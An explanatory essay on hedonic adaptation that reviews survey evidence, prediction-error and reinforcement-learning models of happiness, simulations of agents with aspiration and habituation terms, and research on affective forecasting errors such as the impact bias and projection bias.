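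### What a falling rating shows

When a person's rating of her life, house or job rises after a gain and then falls back, she may enjoy it less, or she may only be judging it by a higher standard. The rating alone doesn't show which. If standards tend to rise after gains, ratings will exaggerate the fading. The Swedish lottery winners' ratings would then understate their lasting satisfaction, and some of the fading among the families with new houses would be recalibration. Recalibration is less likely to explain the fading after the laboratory purchases, because few people change their standard for a keychain within a day.

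Reports of momentary feeling are least open to the objection. *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 2008) contrasts a patient's general judgement, "my quality of life is very good despite the chemotherapy", with her report that she felt lousy yesterday. The second answer depends much less on what she thinks her life ought to be like. The dialysis study is therefore the strongest evidence here that feelings themselves adapt, though only to a misfortune. Momentary reports are less suited to studying gains, because a person can be glad of her house without thinking about it when the beeper goes off.

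Asking people whether they are more satisfied than a year ago also avoids numerical ratings, and it would probably distinguish Ana from Ben. But it relies on memory, so it works best over short intervals, with the same people answering every few months. Observing behaviour requires neither a scale nor a good memory, but what people do also depends on their alternatives. Ana might move again because she has seen better houses, even though she enjoys her own as much as ever.

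## Why does satisfaction fade?

People's ratings may decline partly because they score more strictly, but patients' reports of their momentary moods suggest that feelings adapt too. Psychologists explain this mainly by changes in what people notice, what they can explain and what they hope for. Some neuroscientists and computer scientists instead treat happiness as partly a learning signal, which weakens once an outcome is predictable.

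### Attention, explanations and aspirations

A new car pleases its owner only while she notices it, and after a month she mostly thinks about the traffic. *Is Lasting Change Possible?* (Armenta, Jacobs Bao and colleagues, 2014) credits Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler with the view that a circumstance affects well-being for as long as it draws attention. It also cites a study in which people who stayed aware of a good change in their lives adapted to it more slowly. Frederick and Loewenstein suggested that attention might move on because strong feelings are distracting, and someone absorbed in joy could miss a new danger or opportunity.

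People enjoy a surprise less once they can explain it. In an experiment by Timothy Wilson and others, researchers walked up to people in a library and gave each of them a dollar coin attached to a card. One version of the card explained why the person was getting the money, while the other mentioned only a society that carried out random acts of kindness. The vague card improved people's mood more. This shows that an explanation weakens the pleasure of a small gift, but not that explanations wear away the pleasure of a pay rise over several years.

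People's aspirations can also rise. In an example from Armenta and colleagues, a woman is delighted when her husband starts washing the dishes every day. Then she comes to expect it, and would need him to vacuum too to feel the same delight. Jacobs Bao and others found that aspirations did harm when people could no longer fulfil them. They found no relationship between how high people's aspirations were and their well-being, so high aspirations don't seem to be harmful in themselves.

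### Variety and appreciation

*The Challenge of Staying Happier* (Sheldon and Lyubomirsky, 2012) combined these ideas in the hedonic adaptation prevention model. After a good change, such as a new relationship, happiness can fall because the change brings fewer pleasant events and emotions over time, or because the pleasant events raise the person's aspirations, so that she takes them for granted and wants more. In the model, variety slows both processes, since people adapt most easily to things that stay the same. Appreciation keeps aspirations down, because someone who feels lucky to have her partner is less likely to wish for a better one.

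To test the model, Sheldon and Lyubomirsky measured people's well-being, asked them six weeks later about a recent good change in their lives, and checked at a follow-up how much of the boost in well-being was left. People had kept more of the boost if the change was still bringing them pleasant events and emotions, and less if their aspirations had risen. Those who reported more variety or appreciation had lower aspirations.

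Nobody assigned these people to be appreciative, though, so their appreciation may partly be a result of their satisfaction, since someone whose new relationship is going well has more to appreciate. Part of the model also describes a change in circumstances, which isn't adaptation in the strict sense. If a couple stop giving dinner parties and taking trips, their life has become duller. Rising aspirations are a better candidate for true adaptation, because they can make a couple less satisfied with a marriage that is as good as it was.

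Experiments provide somewhat better evidence for variety. Armenta and colleagues describe one in which researchers asked people to perform acts of kindness and told a randomly chosen group to vary them. That group kept its boost in happiness better than people who repeated the same acts. In another, people made either a one-off change to their lives or one that would keep varying. Well-being rose most among those who said their change had added variety, but people may also see a change as more varied because it made them happy. These experiments lasted only weeks, so variety may just postpone adaptation. Armenta and colleagues call for many more experiments.

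Familiar things can contain more variety than people think. O'Brien asked some visitors leaving a museum exhibit on genetics how much they would enjoy going round again, and sent others straight back in. The repeat visit was more enjoyable than people predicted, partly, he thinks, because visitors noticed things they had missed. A monthly bank transfer offers less to notice than an exhibit, which may be one reason it is hard to stay delighted with a salary.

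### Wanting and liking

People can lose their enjoyment of something without losing their desire for it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the pleasure something gives "liking" and the motivation to seek it "wanting". In experiments that he and Terry Robinson reviewed in 1998, rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in certain parts of the brain no longer sought food, but they still made the facial movements that go with pleasure when researchers put sugar in their mouths.

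*Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield) summarises incentive salience, the theory behind this distinction. An animal's liking for sugar reflects a stored value, while its wanting also depends on its present bodily state. Hungry animals approach food faster, and their speed changes as soon as their hunger does, without any new training. Something similar may be true of people and money. An employee may barely enjoy her last pay rise and still work hard for the next one.

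Juechems and Summerfield also have a proposal about where reward comes from. They suggest that people carry around target levels for things such as savings or professional status, much as the body has a target level for water, and that reward is progress towards the target:

reward = old distance from the target − new distance from the target

Suppose a man wants £10,000 in savings. Going from £6,000 to £7,000 cuts the distance to his goal from £4,000 to £3,000, so it counts as a reward of 1,000. Once he has £10,000, keeping it brings no reward, because the distance can't shrink further. The reward stops on the day he reaches the target, so this is more like the runner's flatness after her marathon than the slow fading of pleasure after a pay rise.

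### Happiness and prediction errors

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward she expected:

She expects £2 and receives £5: error = 5 − 2 = +3

She expects £5 and receives £5: error = 5 − 5 = 0

Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward received and the reward expected, and that the brain learns from them. If happiness also depends on these errors, a gain will stop making people happy once they expect it.

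Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues tested this with a gambling task in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014). Twenty-six people in a brain scanner made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment. Their money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change that was not statistically significant.

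The researchers could predict the ups and downs in people's ratings much better with a formula based on recent guaranteed rewards, the expected values of recent gambles, and recent prediction errors. Older events counted for less. With the average forgetting factor of 0.61 per choice, a £1 prize from five choices ago had 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the effect of a £1 prize just received. On average, the formula accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's ratings.

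The same outcome could therefore raise or lower happiness, depending on the alternative. An outcome of £0 lowered happiness if the alternative was winning £2 (expected value £1, error −£1), but raised it if the alternative was losing £2 (expected value −£1, error +£1).

Expectations had two opposite effects. A promising gamble made people happier as soon as they chose it, even if they never learned the outcome, but it also reduced the pleasure of the prize. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, quote weights from the scanner experiment of 0.35 for the expected value and 0.8 for the prediction error. Together these give

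0.35·expected value + 0.8·(prize − expected value) = 0.8·prize − 0.45·expected value

so the overall effect of expecting more is negative. Rutledge and colleagues apply this to airlines. News of a one-hour delay should please the average passenger if the airline has already warned of an even chance of six hours. If we count each hour as −1 and the other possibility was no delay, the expected value was −3, and the result is −0.8 + 1.35 = +0.55. (They add that the warning might have other costs for the airline.)

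The pattern of weights was similar in 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. But Daswani and Leike reanalysed those data and found that a formula that ignored expectations and simply added up past rewards, giving recent ones more weight, did almost as well. For the typical player, it explained 46% of the variation, against 47% for the formula of Rutledge and colleagues. The phone game was a poor test of which formula was right, because the expected reward was close to zero.

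A small laboratory experiment is more informative. Rutledge and colleagues had 21 people choose gambles and hid half of the outcomes from them, which separated the effect of choosing a gamble from the effect of its result. Happiness rose with the size of the prize and fell with the amount people had expected, as the prediction-error account requires.

Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people adapt to lasting changes by updating their expectations. Their task doesn't demonstrate hedonic adaptation, though, because each prize was a single event and not a lasting improvement.

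### The trouble with a predictable good life

Daswani and Leike went further and defined happiness as a kind of prediction error. Their definition is for agents in reinforcement learning, programs that try actions, receive numerical rewards and learn which actions pay. It says nothing about whether such a program feels anything. At each step,

happiness = r + γ·V̂(new) − V̂(old)

Here r is the reward just received, and V̂ is the agent's estimate, made before and after the step, of all the reward still to come. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Computer scientists call the expression the temporal-difference error. An unexpectedly large reward raises it, and so does good news about the future. In one of their examples, Mary gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a pleasant surprise, but the news outweighs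 it.

Suppose a permanent pay rise is worth 10 a month and γ is 0.9. All the future payments together are then worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. When the employee unexpectedly hears about the rise, her happiness under the formula is 0 + 0.9·100 − 0 = 90. When the first payment arrives, her happiness is 10 + 0.9·100 − 100 = 0, and every later payment also gives 0.

Daswani and Leike prove in general that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. Good and bad luck can still move its happiness up and down, but they cancel out on average. The proof applies equally to a miserable life. If someone loses 10 every month and knows it, her happiness is −10 − 90 + 100 = 0, the same as for the employee with the rise. This full treadmill is clearly wrong as an account of people, because men who stay unemployed and people with severe disabilities remain less satisfied for years,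 even though they presumably know their situation very well.

Daswani and Leike reply that happiness is distinct from pleasure, which they identify with the reward r itself, so the employee still gets 10 units of pleasure a month. On this view a predictable good life is still good, but happiness is only a small part of what makes it good. They also argue that happiness shouldn't depend on the raw size of rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices. But a lifelong headache that persisted whatever one did wouldn't change any choices either, and it would still be bad. Their definition also doesn't explain why people have different usual levels of happiness. They suggest that brain chemistry differs, or that people learn to use the word "happy" for different levels.

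The timing is also a problem for the prediction-error explanation. Once an employee has read the letter announcing her pay rise, she knows exactly what she will earn, so later payments shouldn't surprise her. Yet German employees' extra job satisfaction after a pay rise shrank over years, and families in Latin America were still much more satisfied 16 months after moving into a new house. If prediction errors explain this, the expectation involved would have to be a slower, more emotional standard that lags behind what the person knows, rather than an ordinary belief about what she has. That is close to the reference level in the pay-rise model, but it weakens the link with the gambling task, where people immediately worked out the odds from the screen.

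### Can being hard to please be useful?

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) used simulations to investigate why people would have emotions that keep them from staying satisfied. They separated the task reward, which measures how well an agent is doing, from the subjective reward, which the agent learns from. A designer who wants a high task reward may do best by having the agent learn from a different signal. By analogy, natural selection favours animals that leave many offspring, whatever feelings led them to do it.

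The subjective reward in these simulations was

f = w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q) + w₃·(r − ρ)

The first term is the task reward r. The second represents habituation, because Q, the agent's current estimate of the reward its action will lead to, rises as the agent learns that the action is rewarded. The third represents comparison with a standard, the aspiration level ρ, which the designer sets. The three weights are separate from the w of the pay-rise model. The habituation term compares the reward from one step with an estimate of reward over many steps, so it isn't quite a reward prediction error, and it is often negative even when nothing has gone wrong.

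The agents lived in a maze of 7 by 7 squares. One square held food, worth +1 for each step spent there. A few others held poison, worth −1, or were traps that were hard to leave. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with different aspiration levels, in 100 versions of each maze. The table gives the average total task reward for the best agent of each type. The rows aren't comparable because the agents' lifetimes differed.

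| Maze | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, agent can remain there | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands on a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Larger maze of 13 by 13 squares | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

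In the first maze, the comparison-only agent beat the standard agent by 2,097 to 1,322. A corridor of four squares with food at the far end shows why. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square gives the agent 0 − 0.95 = −0.95. The next square is unvisited and its estimated value is still 0, so the agent rates moving on above staying or going back. It keeps moving until it reaches the food, which gives 1 − 0.95 = +0.05, and stays there. The standard agent gets 0 from every empty square, so it has no reason to prefer new squares to old ones and finds the food by chance.

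The result supports comparison rather than habituation. The winning agent in the first maze had an aspiration level of 0.9 and a comparison weight of 0.4, so its satisfaction never faded after it found the food. It received 0.4·(1 − 0.9) = 0.04 at every step for the rest of its life. The habituation-only agent did only slightly better than the standard agent, and the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. In the second maze, this agent's subjective reward rose briefly on the first few visits to the food and then returned to a steady level, which Dubey and colleagues liken to the hedonic treadmill. It collected almost exactly as much food as the standard agent.

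### Where habituation helped

Habituation was more useful when the food moved. After the agent has sat on the food in the corridor for a long time, with a discount factor of 0.99, the standard agent's estimate for that square approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while the comparison-only agent's approaches 0.05/0.01 = 5. If habituation and comparison both have a weight of 1, the estimate settles at about 1.04, because the habituation term keeps subtracting whatever the agent has come to expect.

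When the food disappears, the standard agent receives 0, and its estimate of 100 falls so slowly that the agent may wait at the empty square until the simulation ends. The comparison-only agent receives −0.95 and soon leaves. The agent that also habituates receives about −0.95 − 1.04 = −1.99 and leaves even sooner. An agent gives up its old food more easily if it never came to value that food very highly.

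In the larger maze, habituation helped in a different way. Every time the comparison-only agent ate, it was sent back to empty squares, and each visit lowered their estimated value a little further. Eventually some agents began to avoid the food because eating led back to those squares. In one run, an agent right next to the food had learned to reach it in three steps instead of one. Habituation prevented this because when an agent expects something negative from an empty square and gets 0, the habituation term is positive, so the estimate stops falling. This benefit comes from getting used to something bad, so it doesn't explain why pleasure in the food should fade.

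Aspirations that were too high also did harm, because when nearly every square gave a strongly negative signal, the agent learned little about which squares were better. If aspirations were too low, it settled for empty squares. The agents that collected the most food usually received a moderately negative signal for part of their lives.

Dubey and colleagues also simulated agents choosing repeatedly among ten slot machines. When the machines paid almost the same, comparing rewards with an aspiration level didn't improve the agents' earnings and only lowered their subjective reward. When the payouts drifted at random, agents with a fixed aspiration level earned less than those with none. Agents whose aspiration level rose at every step earned the most, averaging 34,609 against 32,220 for the standard agent. Their subjective reward kept falling as they earned more, which is the closest any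 of the simulations came to a person who gets richer and is never satisfied. But this result came from a rising aspiration level, and the researchers had chosen its rate of increase by searching for the one that worked best.

### Why a mastered goal loses its pull

Dubey's agents all had a built-in goal. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) considers how an agent might choose its own goals. An agent that picked the goal with the highest value would keep returning to one it had already mastered, and might solve the same maze forever. Gershman proposes that the agent instead pursue goals likely to bring positive surprises. He measures these by expected prediction error, the discounted total of the prediction errors the agent expects on the way to the goal.

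The total simplifies neatly. Let R₀, R₁, R₂ be the rewards at successive steps and V̂₀, V̂₁, V̂₂ the agent's estimates of future reward. The first few discounted errors are

R₀ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀

γR₁ + γ²V̂₂ − γV̂₁

γ²R₂ + γ³V̂₃ − γ²V̂₂

When we add them up, +γV̂₁ in the first line cancels −γV̂₁ in the second, +γ²V̂₂ in the second cancels −γ²V̂₂ in the third, and so on. Only the discounted rewards and the starting estimate −V̂₀ are left. The expected total of the discounted rewards is the true value V, so the expected prediction error is

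U = V − V̂

where V̂ is the starting estimate. The derivation assumes that the estimates stay fixed, or change slowly, while the agent adds up the errors.

Suppose that solving a puzzle has a true value of 10. When an agent doesn't yet expect to solve it, V̂ = 0 and the puzzle's pull is U = 10. Halfway through learning, V̂ = 5 and U = 5. Once the agent has mastered the puzzle and knows it has, V̂ = 10 and U = 0. The puzzle is still worth 10, but the agent has no reason to choose it over something new.

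Gershman also considers a mixture of value and surprise, αV + (1 − α)U, which equals V − (1 − α)V̂. With α = 0.2, the puzzle's attraction falls from 10 to 2 instead of to 0. The pay-rise model with w = 0.2 has the same start and end points, but here learning causes the fall, and it reduces the goal's attraction rather than the pleasure of having reached it.

Gershman links his theory to hedonic adaptation partly through the 1978 study of lottery winners, which is too small and too poorly designed to provide strong evidence. Other findings fit the theory better. People choose tasks at which they are improving over tasks that are very easy or very hard. They also tend to prefer payments that rise over time, even if the total is lower, which makes sense if they value improvement itself.

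If only surprise counts, a person who knows exactly how good a holiday will be, and that she can get there, has no reason to go, because V̂ = V before she leaves. If she overrates the holiday, U is negative and she should avoid it, yet people eagerly pursue things they overrate. Giving some weight to value, as in the mixture, fixes part of this problem, but then surprise no longer draws her to the holiday. Gershman says that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and that researchers still need to test whether it predicts which goals people choose.

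### Happiness as a measuring instrument

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) derives a moving standard for happiness from an economic argument, without any learning agents. It treats happiness as a tool for comparing options. It assumes that the brain can produce only so much pleasure or misery, and that people can't detect very small differences in how good they expect two options to feel. Rayo and Becker compare the moving standard to the pupil of an eye, which opens in the dark so that the eye can tell dim lights apart.

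A hypothetical gatherer's happiness runs from 0 to 1, and she can't detect differences of 0.1 or less. If this scale is spread evenly over harvests from 0 to 100 pieces of fruit, a route that yields 55 pieces feels only 0.05 better than one that yields 50, so she can't tell which to take. If the scale covers only harvests from 40 to 60, the difference is 0.25 and she can easily tell. But when the season improves and every route yields between 80 and 100, all of them are at the top of the scale, and she can't tell them apart until it moves up to cover 80 to 100. Once it does, a harvest of 60, which used to make her as happy as she could be, is below the bottom of the scale.

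Rayo and Becker show that in their basic model, as errors in perception become very small, the best scale has happiness jump from its lowest to its highest level at a single threshold. The threshold should follow what the person can currently achieve, so it depends on her own past results and on what her peers achieve. This explains both adaptation and social comparison in the same way, and it predicts that people get used to their neighbours' success as well as their own.

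Rayo and Becker's argument explains why adaptation might be useful even to someone who already knows what every option offers. Dubey and colleagues regard their explanation as complementary, because a learner could benefit from habituation and comparison without a limit on how much it can feel. But Rayo and Becker's prediction that happiness keeps returning to its long-term average is too strong, for the same reason as the original treadmill theory. Their model also concerns choices between available options, so it gives no obvious reason to adapt to something nobody can change, such as a permanent disability, although people do partly adapt to it. Frederick and Loewenstein's idea that strong feelings are distracting and tiring may explain that adaptation better.

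### From simulations to people

A simulation can show that a signal that fades, or is hard to satisfy, sometimes helps a learner. This means adaptation need not be a defect, even if it makes people less happy. A simulation can also show which part of a mechanism produces the benefit. In the first maze, for example, the comparison-only agent did best without adapting at all.

It is much harder to establish whether evolution gave people such a signal for this reason. Dubey and colleagues chose the best weights separately for each environment, and those weights differed. The best aspiration level rose over time with the drifting slot machines but fell in a version of the larger maze. Nobody knows which environment is more like the one humans evolved in. The standard agent was also a weak baseline, since it explored mainly by making random moves. A learner can explore well without being dissatisfied.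 When the ten slot machines had fixed odds, a well-known algorithm that gives a bonus to rarely tried options earned 4,876, compared with 4,796 for the best agent with changing aspirations.

Dubey and colleagues treat the subjective reward as the agent's happiness, but they acknowledge that this blurs the distinction between wanting and liking. A negative reward that drives an agent out of an empty square might correspond to misery in a person, or just to an urge to look elsewhere. Unlike people, their agents also can't compare themselves with each other or change their own aspirations.

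Experiments with people could test the central claim more directly. For example, researchers could make every gamble in the gambling task permanently more generous halfway through. If expectations drive adaptation, happiness should jump and then fall back as players learn the new odds. Players told the new odds at the start should show a much smaller jump once play began. If attention matters more, happiness should fade at about the same speed in both groups, and reminders of how much better the odds had become should partly restore it.

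## Is it a mistake to choose what will fade?

Someone who works for years towards a bigger house and soon stops noticing it may seem to have made a mistake. The usual argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People choose whatever they expect to make them feel best.
2. They underestimate how much they will adapt.
3. So they choose things that fade too often.

The argument is partly right. People overestimate how long some feelings will last, although the evidence is better for losses than for gains. The first premise is weaker, because people often choose an option they expect to make them less happy.

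### Forecasts about tenure

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. The impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strong those feelings will be or how long they will last. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) provided the best-known evidence for it in a study of tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse after a trial period of several years.

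They wrote to current and former assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin. Thirty-three who had not yet faced the decision predicted how happy they would be at various times after getting tenure and after failing to get it. Another 47 who had got tenure in the past ten years, and 20 who had not, reported how happy they actually were. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| | Predicted | Reported |
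|---|---|---|
| Got tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Failed to get tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Got tenure, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Failed to get tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. The reported difference was about 0.5, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this size. Their predictions for years six to ten were about right, so they knew they would adapt but expected it to take longer than it did.

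Only seven people in the study had failed to get tenure within the past five years. Also, one group made the predictions and another reported the results. Gilbert and colleagues pointed out that the people who would be most miserable without tenure may work hardest to get it, so those who failed would mostly be people who cared less.

The bias was about twice as large for failure as for success, and in other studies by the same team it almost disappeared for good events. Students without a partner predicted a happiness of 5.79 six months into a relationship, close to the 5.91 that students in new relationships reported. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted 3.89 for two months after one, well below the 5.42 that students with a recent breakup reported. The psychologists combined these results with the tenure study and a study of voters, and found an average bias, measured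 as a correlation, of about 0.4 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones.

They attributed the difference to a kind of psychological immune system. A rejected professor finds reasons to think that the department wasn't worth staying in, and doesn't foresee doing so, while a successful one has nothing to explain away. Whether or not that explanation is right, the most famous study of the impact bias only weakly supports the second premise for attained goals.

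### Did people misunderstand the question?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual way of asking people about their happiness exaggerates the bias. Before an election, a researcher asks a voter to imagine that her candidate has won and to predict how happy she will be in general. She may take this to mean how happy she will be when she thinks about the victory. After the election, the researcher asks how happy she is in general, without mentioning the election, and she answers about her life as a whole.

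They tested this with 394 students around the 2008 American presidential election. When they asked about happiness in general one to three days after Barack Obama won, his supporters were less happy, and John McCain's supporters much less unhappy, than they had predicted. When they asked specifically about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters felt as bad as they had predicted and Obama's felt slightly better. Predictions and reports correlated at 0.89 with the specific question but at only 0.30 with the general one. In a separate sample, at least three quarters of the people asked the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

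Clearer wording also helped students predict how they would feel after an exam. One group got the usual general question, while the other first answered two extra questions that distinguished their feelings about the grade from their overall mood. Among students who did worse than they expected, the error fell from 1.94 points to 0.63 on a 9-point scale. The result is less clear for students who did better than expected. They had overestimated their happiness by 1.72 points with the usual wording and by 1.34 with the clearer wording. The second figure was not statistically significant, but it comes from only nine students.

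Levine and colleagues had also combined 84 earlier studies. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert objected that Levine's team had left out contrary studies, misclassified others and mixed conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. The original analysis put the bias at 0.80 standard deviations for general questions asked after a delay, 0.37 for specific questions asked after a delay, and about zero for specific questions asked immediately. Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raised the last two figures to 0.53 and 0.50.

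Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected most of the corrections but accepted that people often fail to foresee how quickly they will adapt, and that people expect to think about an event more than they do (focalism). The two sides disagreed mainly about how well people predict the strength of a feeling while they have the event in mind. How long people expect the feeling to last matters more for adaptation, and the 2012 experiments did not test it.

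In *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* (2010), Meyvis, Ratner and Levav asked 73 McCain supporters specifically about the result of the same election, so the wording can't explain any error. The supporters predicted that their happiness with the result would be 1.89 on a 9-point scale, but a week after the election they rated it 2.73. McCain supporters in the other study had been right about the first three days. People may therefore foresee the first few days well but not how soon the feeling will weaken, although one sample was students and the other was adults from a national panel.

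A misunderstanding that spoils a survey answer could also spoil a decision. Someone who wonders how happy a new kitchen would make her may imagine standing in it and admiring it. Her prediction may be accurate for those moments, but she pays too much if she pays as though she will feel that way all day.

### Predictions about purchases and whole lives

Meyvis and colleagues also studied something people wanted. Forty students named an important purchase they were considering and marked on a line how happy they would be at the end of the semester if they made it and if they didn't. Their predictions averaged 7.99 with the purchase and 4.73 without it. About two months later, those who had bought the item averaged 6.23 and those who hadn't averaged 6.65, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

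This is a much larger error about a gain than Gilbert and colleagues found. But only 11 students made the purchase, and they chose whether to buy, so some of the others may have found they didn't need the item. The question was also the general kind that Levine and colleagues criticised, so a student delighted with her new laptop may still have answered mainly about her exams.

National panel surveys let researchers compare people's predictions with how satisfied they are years later. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2019) studied people who had recently married, separated or divorced, lost a spouse, lost a job or become disabled. In their first interview after the event, these people predicted their life satisfaction five years ahead. Odermatt and Stutzer found systematic errors in the predictions, which they attributed at least partly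 to unforeseen adaptation after marriage, widowhood, unemployment and disability.

Marriage is the only gain among those four, and a newlywed who ends up less satisfied than she predicted may have had children or money troubles in the meantime. The result for unemployment is also hard to reconcile with the finding that men who stay out of work barely adapt. Some of the people who were pessimistic after losing a job may have found another.

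People sometimes underestimate their future life satisfaction, whereas the argument requires them to overestimate it. Bertoni and Corazzini (2018), in *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being*, describe a study by Hannes Schwandt in which young Germans wrongly expected their satisfaction to rise over the next five years, while old people wrongly expected theirs to fall. The young people may have failed to foresee that they would adapt to the careers and families they hoped for, or they may have expected careers and families that they didn't get.

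Bertoni and Corazzini followed 13,431 people in the same panel to see what happened after such errors. People whose satisfaction had fallen short of their prediction tended to be less satisfied afterwards, even after adjusting for income, health and each person's usual level of satisfaction. Those whose satisfaction had exceeded their prediction were no more satisfied afterwards. If disappointment itself lowers later satisfaction, someone who expects too much of a new house both overpays for it and is less satisfied afterwards. But whatever made people's lives worse than they expected might also have lasted into the following year and kept their satisfaction low.

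### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) proposed a formula for errors of this kind. They suggested that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much, an error they called projection bias. For example, a hungry shopper buys too much food for next week because she imagines eating it with today's appetite.

Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger or a reference level. A person who is now in state s′ predicts that her utility in a future state s will be

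predicted utility = (1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′)

With α = 0 the prediction is correct. With α = 1 she expects to feel about c exactly as she would feel about it today. (This α is separate from the adaptation rate a.)

Before the employee's pay rise, her reference level is 0, and relative to that level the rise is worth 10 a period. After four periods it will actually give her 2.5, but with α = 0.5 she predicts 0.5·2.5 + 0.5·10 = 6.25.

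| Periods since the rise | What she will feel | What she predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Total | 25.5 | 37.75 |

Suppose she counts only these five periods and cares only about how she feels. If the extra work needed to get the rise lowers her satisfaction by a total of 30, she will do it and regret it. If the work lowers it by 20, she is right to do it, even though most of the pleasure from the rise will fade. If the work lowers it by 40, she will turn it down, as she would with a perfect forecast. Underestimating adaptation leads to a mistake only when the work takes away more satisfaction than the rise brings, but less than she predicted the rise would bring.

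Projection bias also makes her overvalue what she already has. Once her reference level has reached 10, the rise gives her 2 a period. If she lost it, she would feel −8 at first and 0 once she had adapted back. With α = 0.5, she predicts a long-run level of 0.5·0 + 0.5·(−8) = −4, so keeping the rise seems worth 6 a period in the long run when it is really worth 2. She would have overvalued it by the same amount before she got it. So her refusal to give it up is not evidence that she was right to want it.

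The formula fits the predictions of newlyweds and of the newly widowed fairly well, since both groups made them while their feelings were still strong. But focalism would produce the same pattern, and the formula doesn't explain why Gilbert and colleagues found so little bias for good events.

### When the error matters

Even a large forecasting error may leave a choice unchanged. A buyer who overestimates how long she will enjoy a new car probably makes the same error about every car in the showroom, so she may still pick the best one. The error matters when enjoyment of the alternatives fades at different rates. idw's *Happiness research* (2019), a press release on Odermatt and Stutzer's study, gives the example of choosing between possessions and activities, because people adapt easily to material goods but less easily to social circumstances.

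A person who takes a longer commute to afford a bigger house could be making a mistake if she gets used to the extra rooms but never to missing dinner with her family. If she gets used to both equally fast, her errors in predicting how they will affect her may largely cancel out.

### Choosing the less happy option

All of this assumes that people are trying to choose what will make them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested that assumption by giving 2,699 people in the United States pairs of imaginary options. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but allowed only six. People said which option would give them a happier life, which one they would choose, or both.

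On average the two answers agreed 83% of the time. In roughly one case in six, people chose the option they expected to make them less happy. Agreement ranged from well below 50% in some versions of the survey to above 95% in others. It was lowest in scenarios that resembled decisions students considered important in their own lives.

Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor of choice. Benjamin and colleagues also asked about other factors, and those that improved the prediction most were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status. A student might pick the harder degree because it seems more worthwhile, even though they expect to enjoy it less.

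Some of the disagreement must come from careless answering, and in some versions, slightly favoring one option for happiness and the other for choice would count as a conflict. But carelessness would not explain why people were consistently more likely to choose the option with more money than to say it would make them happier. The choices were also hypothetical, so people may have answered as the sort of person they would like to be. That would exaggerate the role of purpose and family, but it is a less plausible explanation for choosing money.

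The finding about money matters to the argument because income is its standard example of a gain that fades. If people take the better-paid job while expecting to be less happy in it, correcting their forecasts won't necessarily change their minds. But Christopher Hsee and others think that people in such cases make a different mistake, giving too little weight to how they will feel and too much to reasons that look solid, such as a larger number. Benjamin and colleagues suggest instead that people care about things besides their own happiness. Those other concerns don't necessarily make the choice reasonable, since people can give too much weight to something they care about.

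### The adaptation exercise

If people choose badly only because they forget about adaptation, reminding them of it should change what they choose. Loewenstein and Ubel describe two experiments in which their team tried this. They asked people to think of good and bad past events and consider whether their feelings about them had grown stronger or weaker over time, and whether their long-term reaction had been larger or smaller than they would have predicted.

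In the first experiment, people rated the quality of life with paraplegia or a below-knee amputation on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings went up after the exercise. Apparently, they had underestimated life with a disability partly because they had not thought enough about adaptation.

The second experiment measured what people would sacrifice to avoid one of four conditions: paraplegia, a below-the-knee amputation, chronic pain or a colostomy (an operation that makes the bowel empty into a bag through an opening in the abdomen). The researchers randomly assigned people to do the exercise or not, and to answer one of two kinds of question. In the standard gamble, people said what risk of death they would accept for a chance of returning to normal health. In the time tradeoff, they said how much of their remaining life they would give up to spend the rest healthy. The exercise had no significant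 effect on either measure for any condition.

Suppose a woman would give up three of her last ten years to avoid paraplegia, only because she expects it would make her miserable. If she comes to think she would be fairly happy with it, she should be willing to give up less time. People in the experiment didn't detectably reduce the time they would give up, which suggests that expected misery wasn't their only reason.

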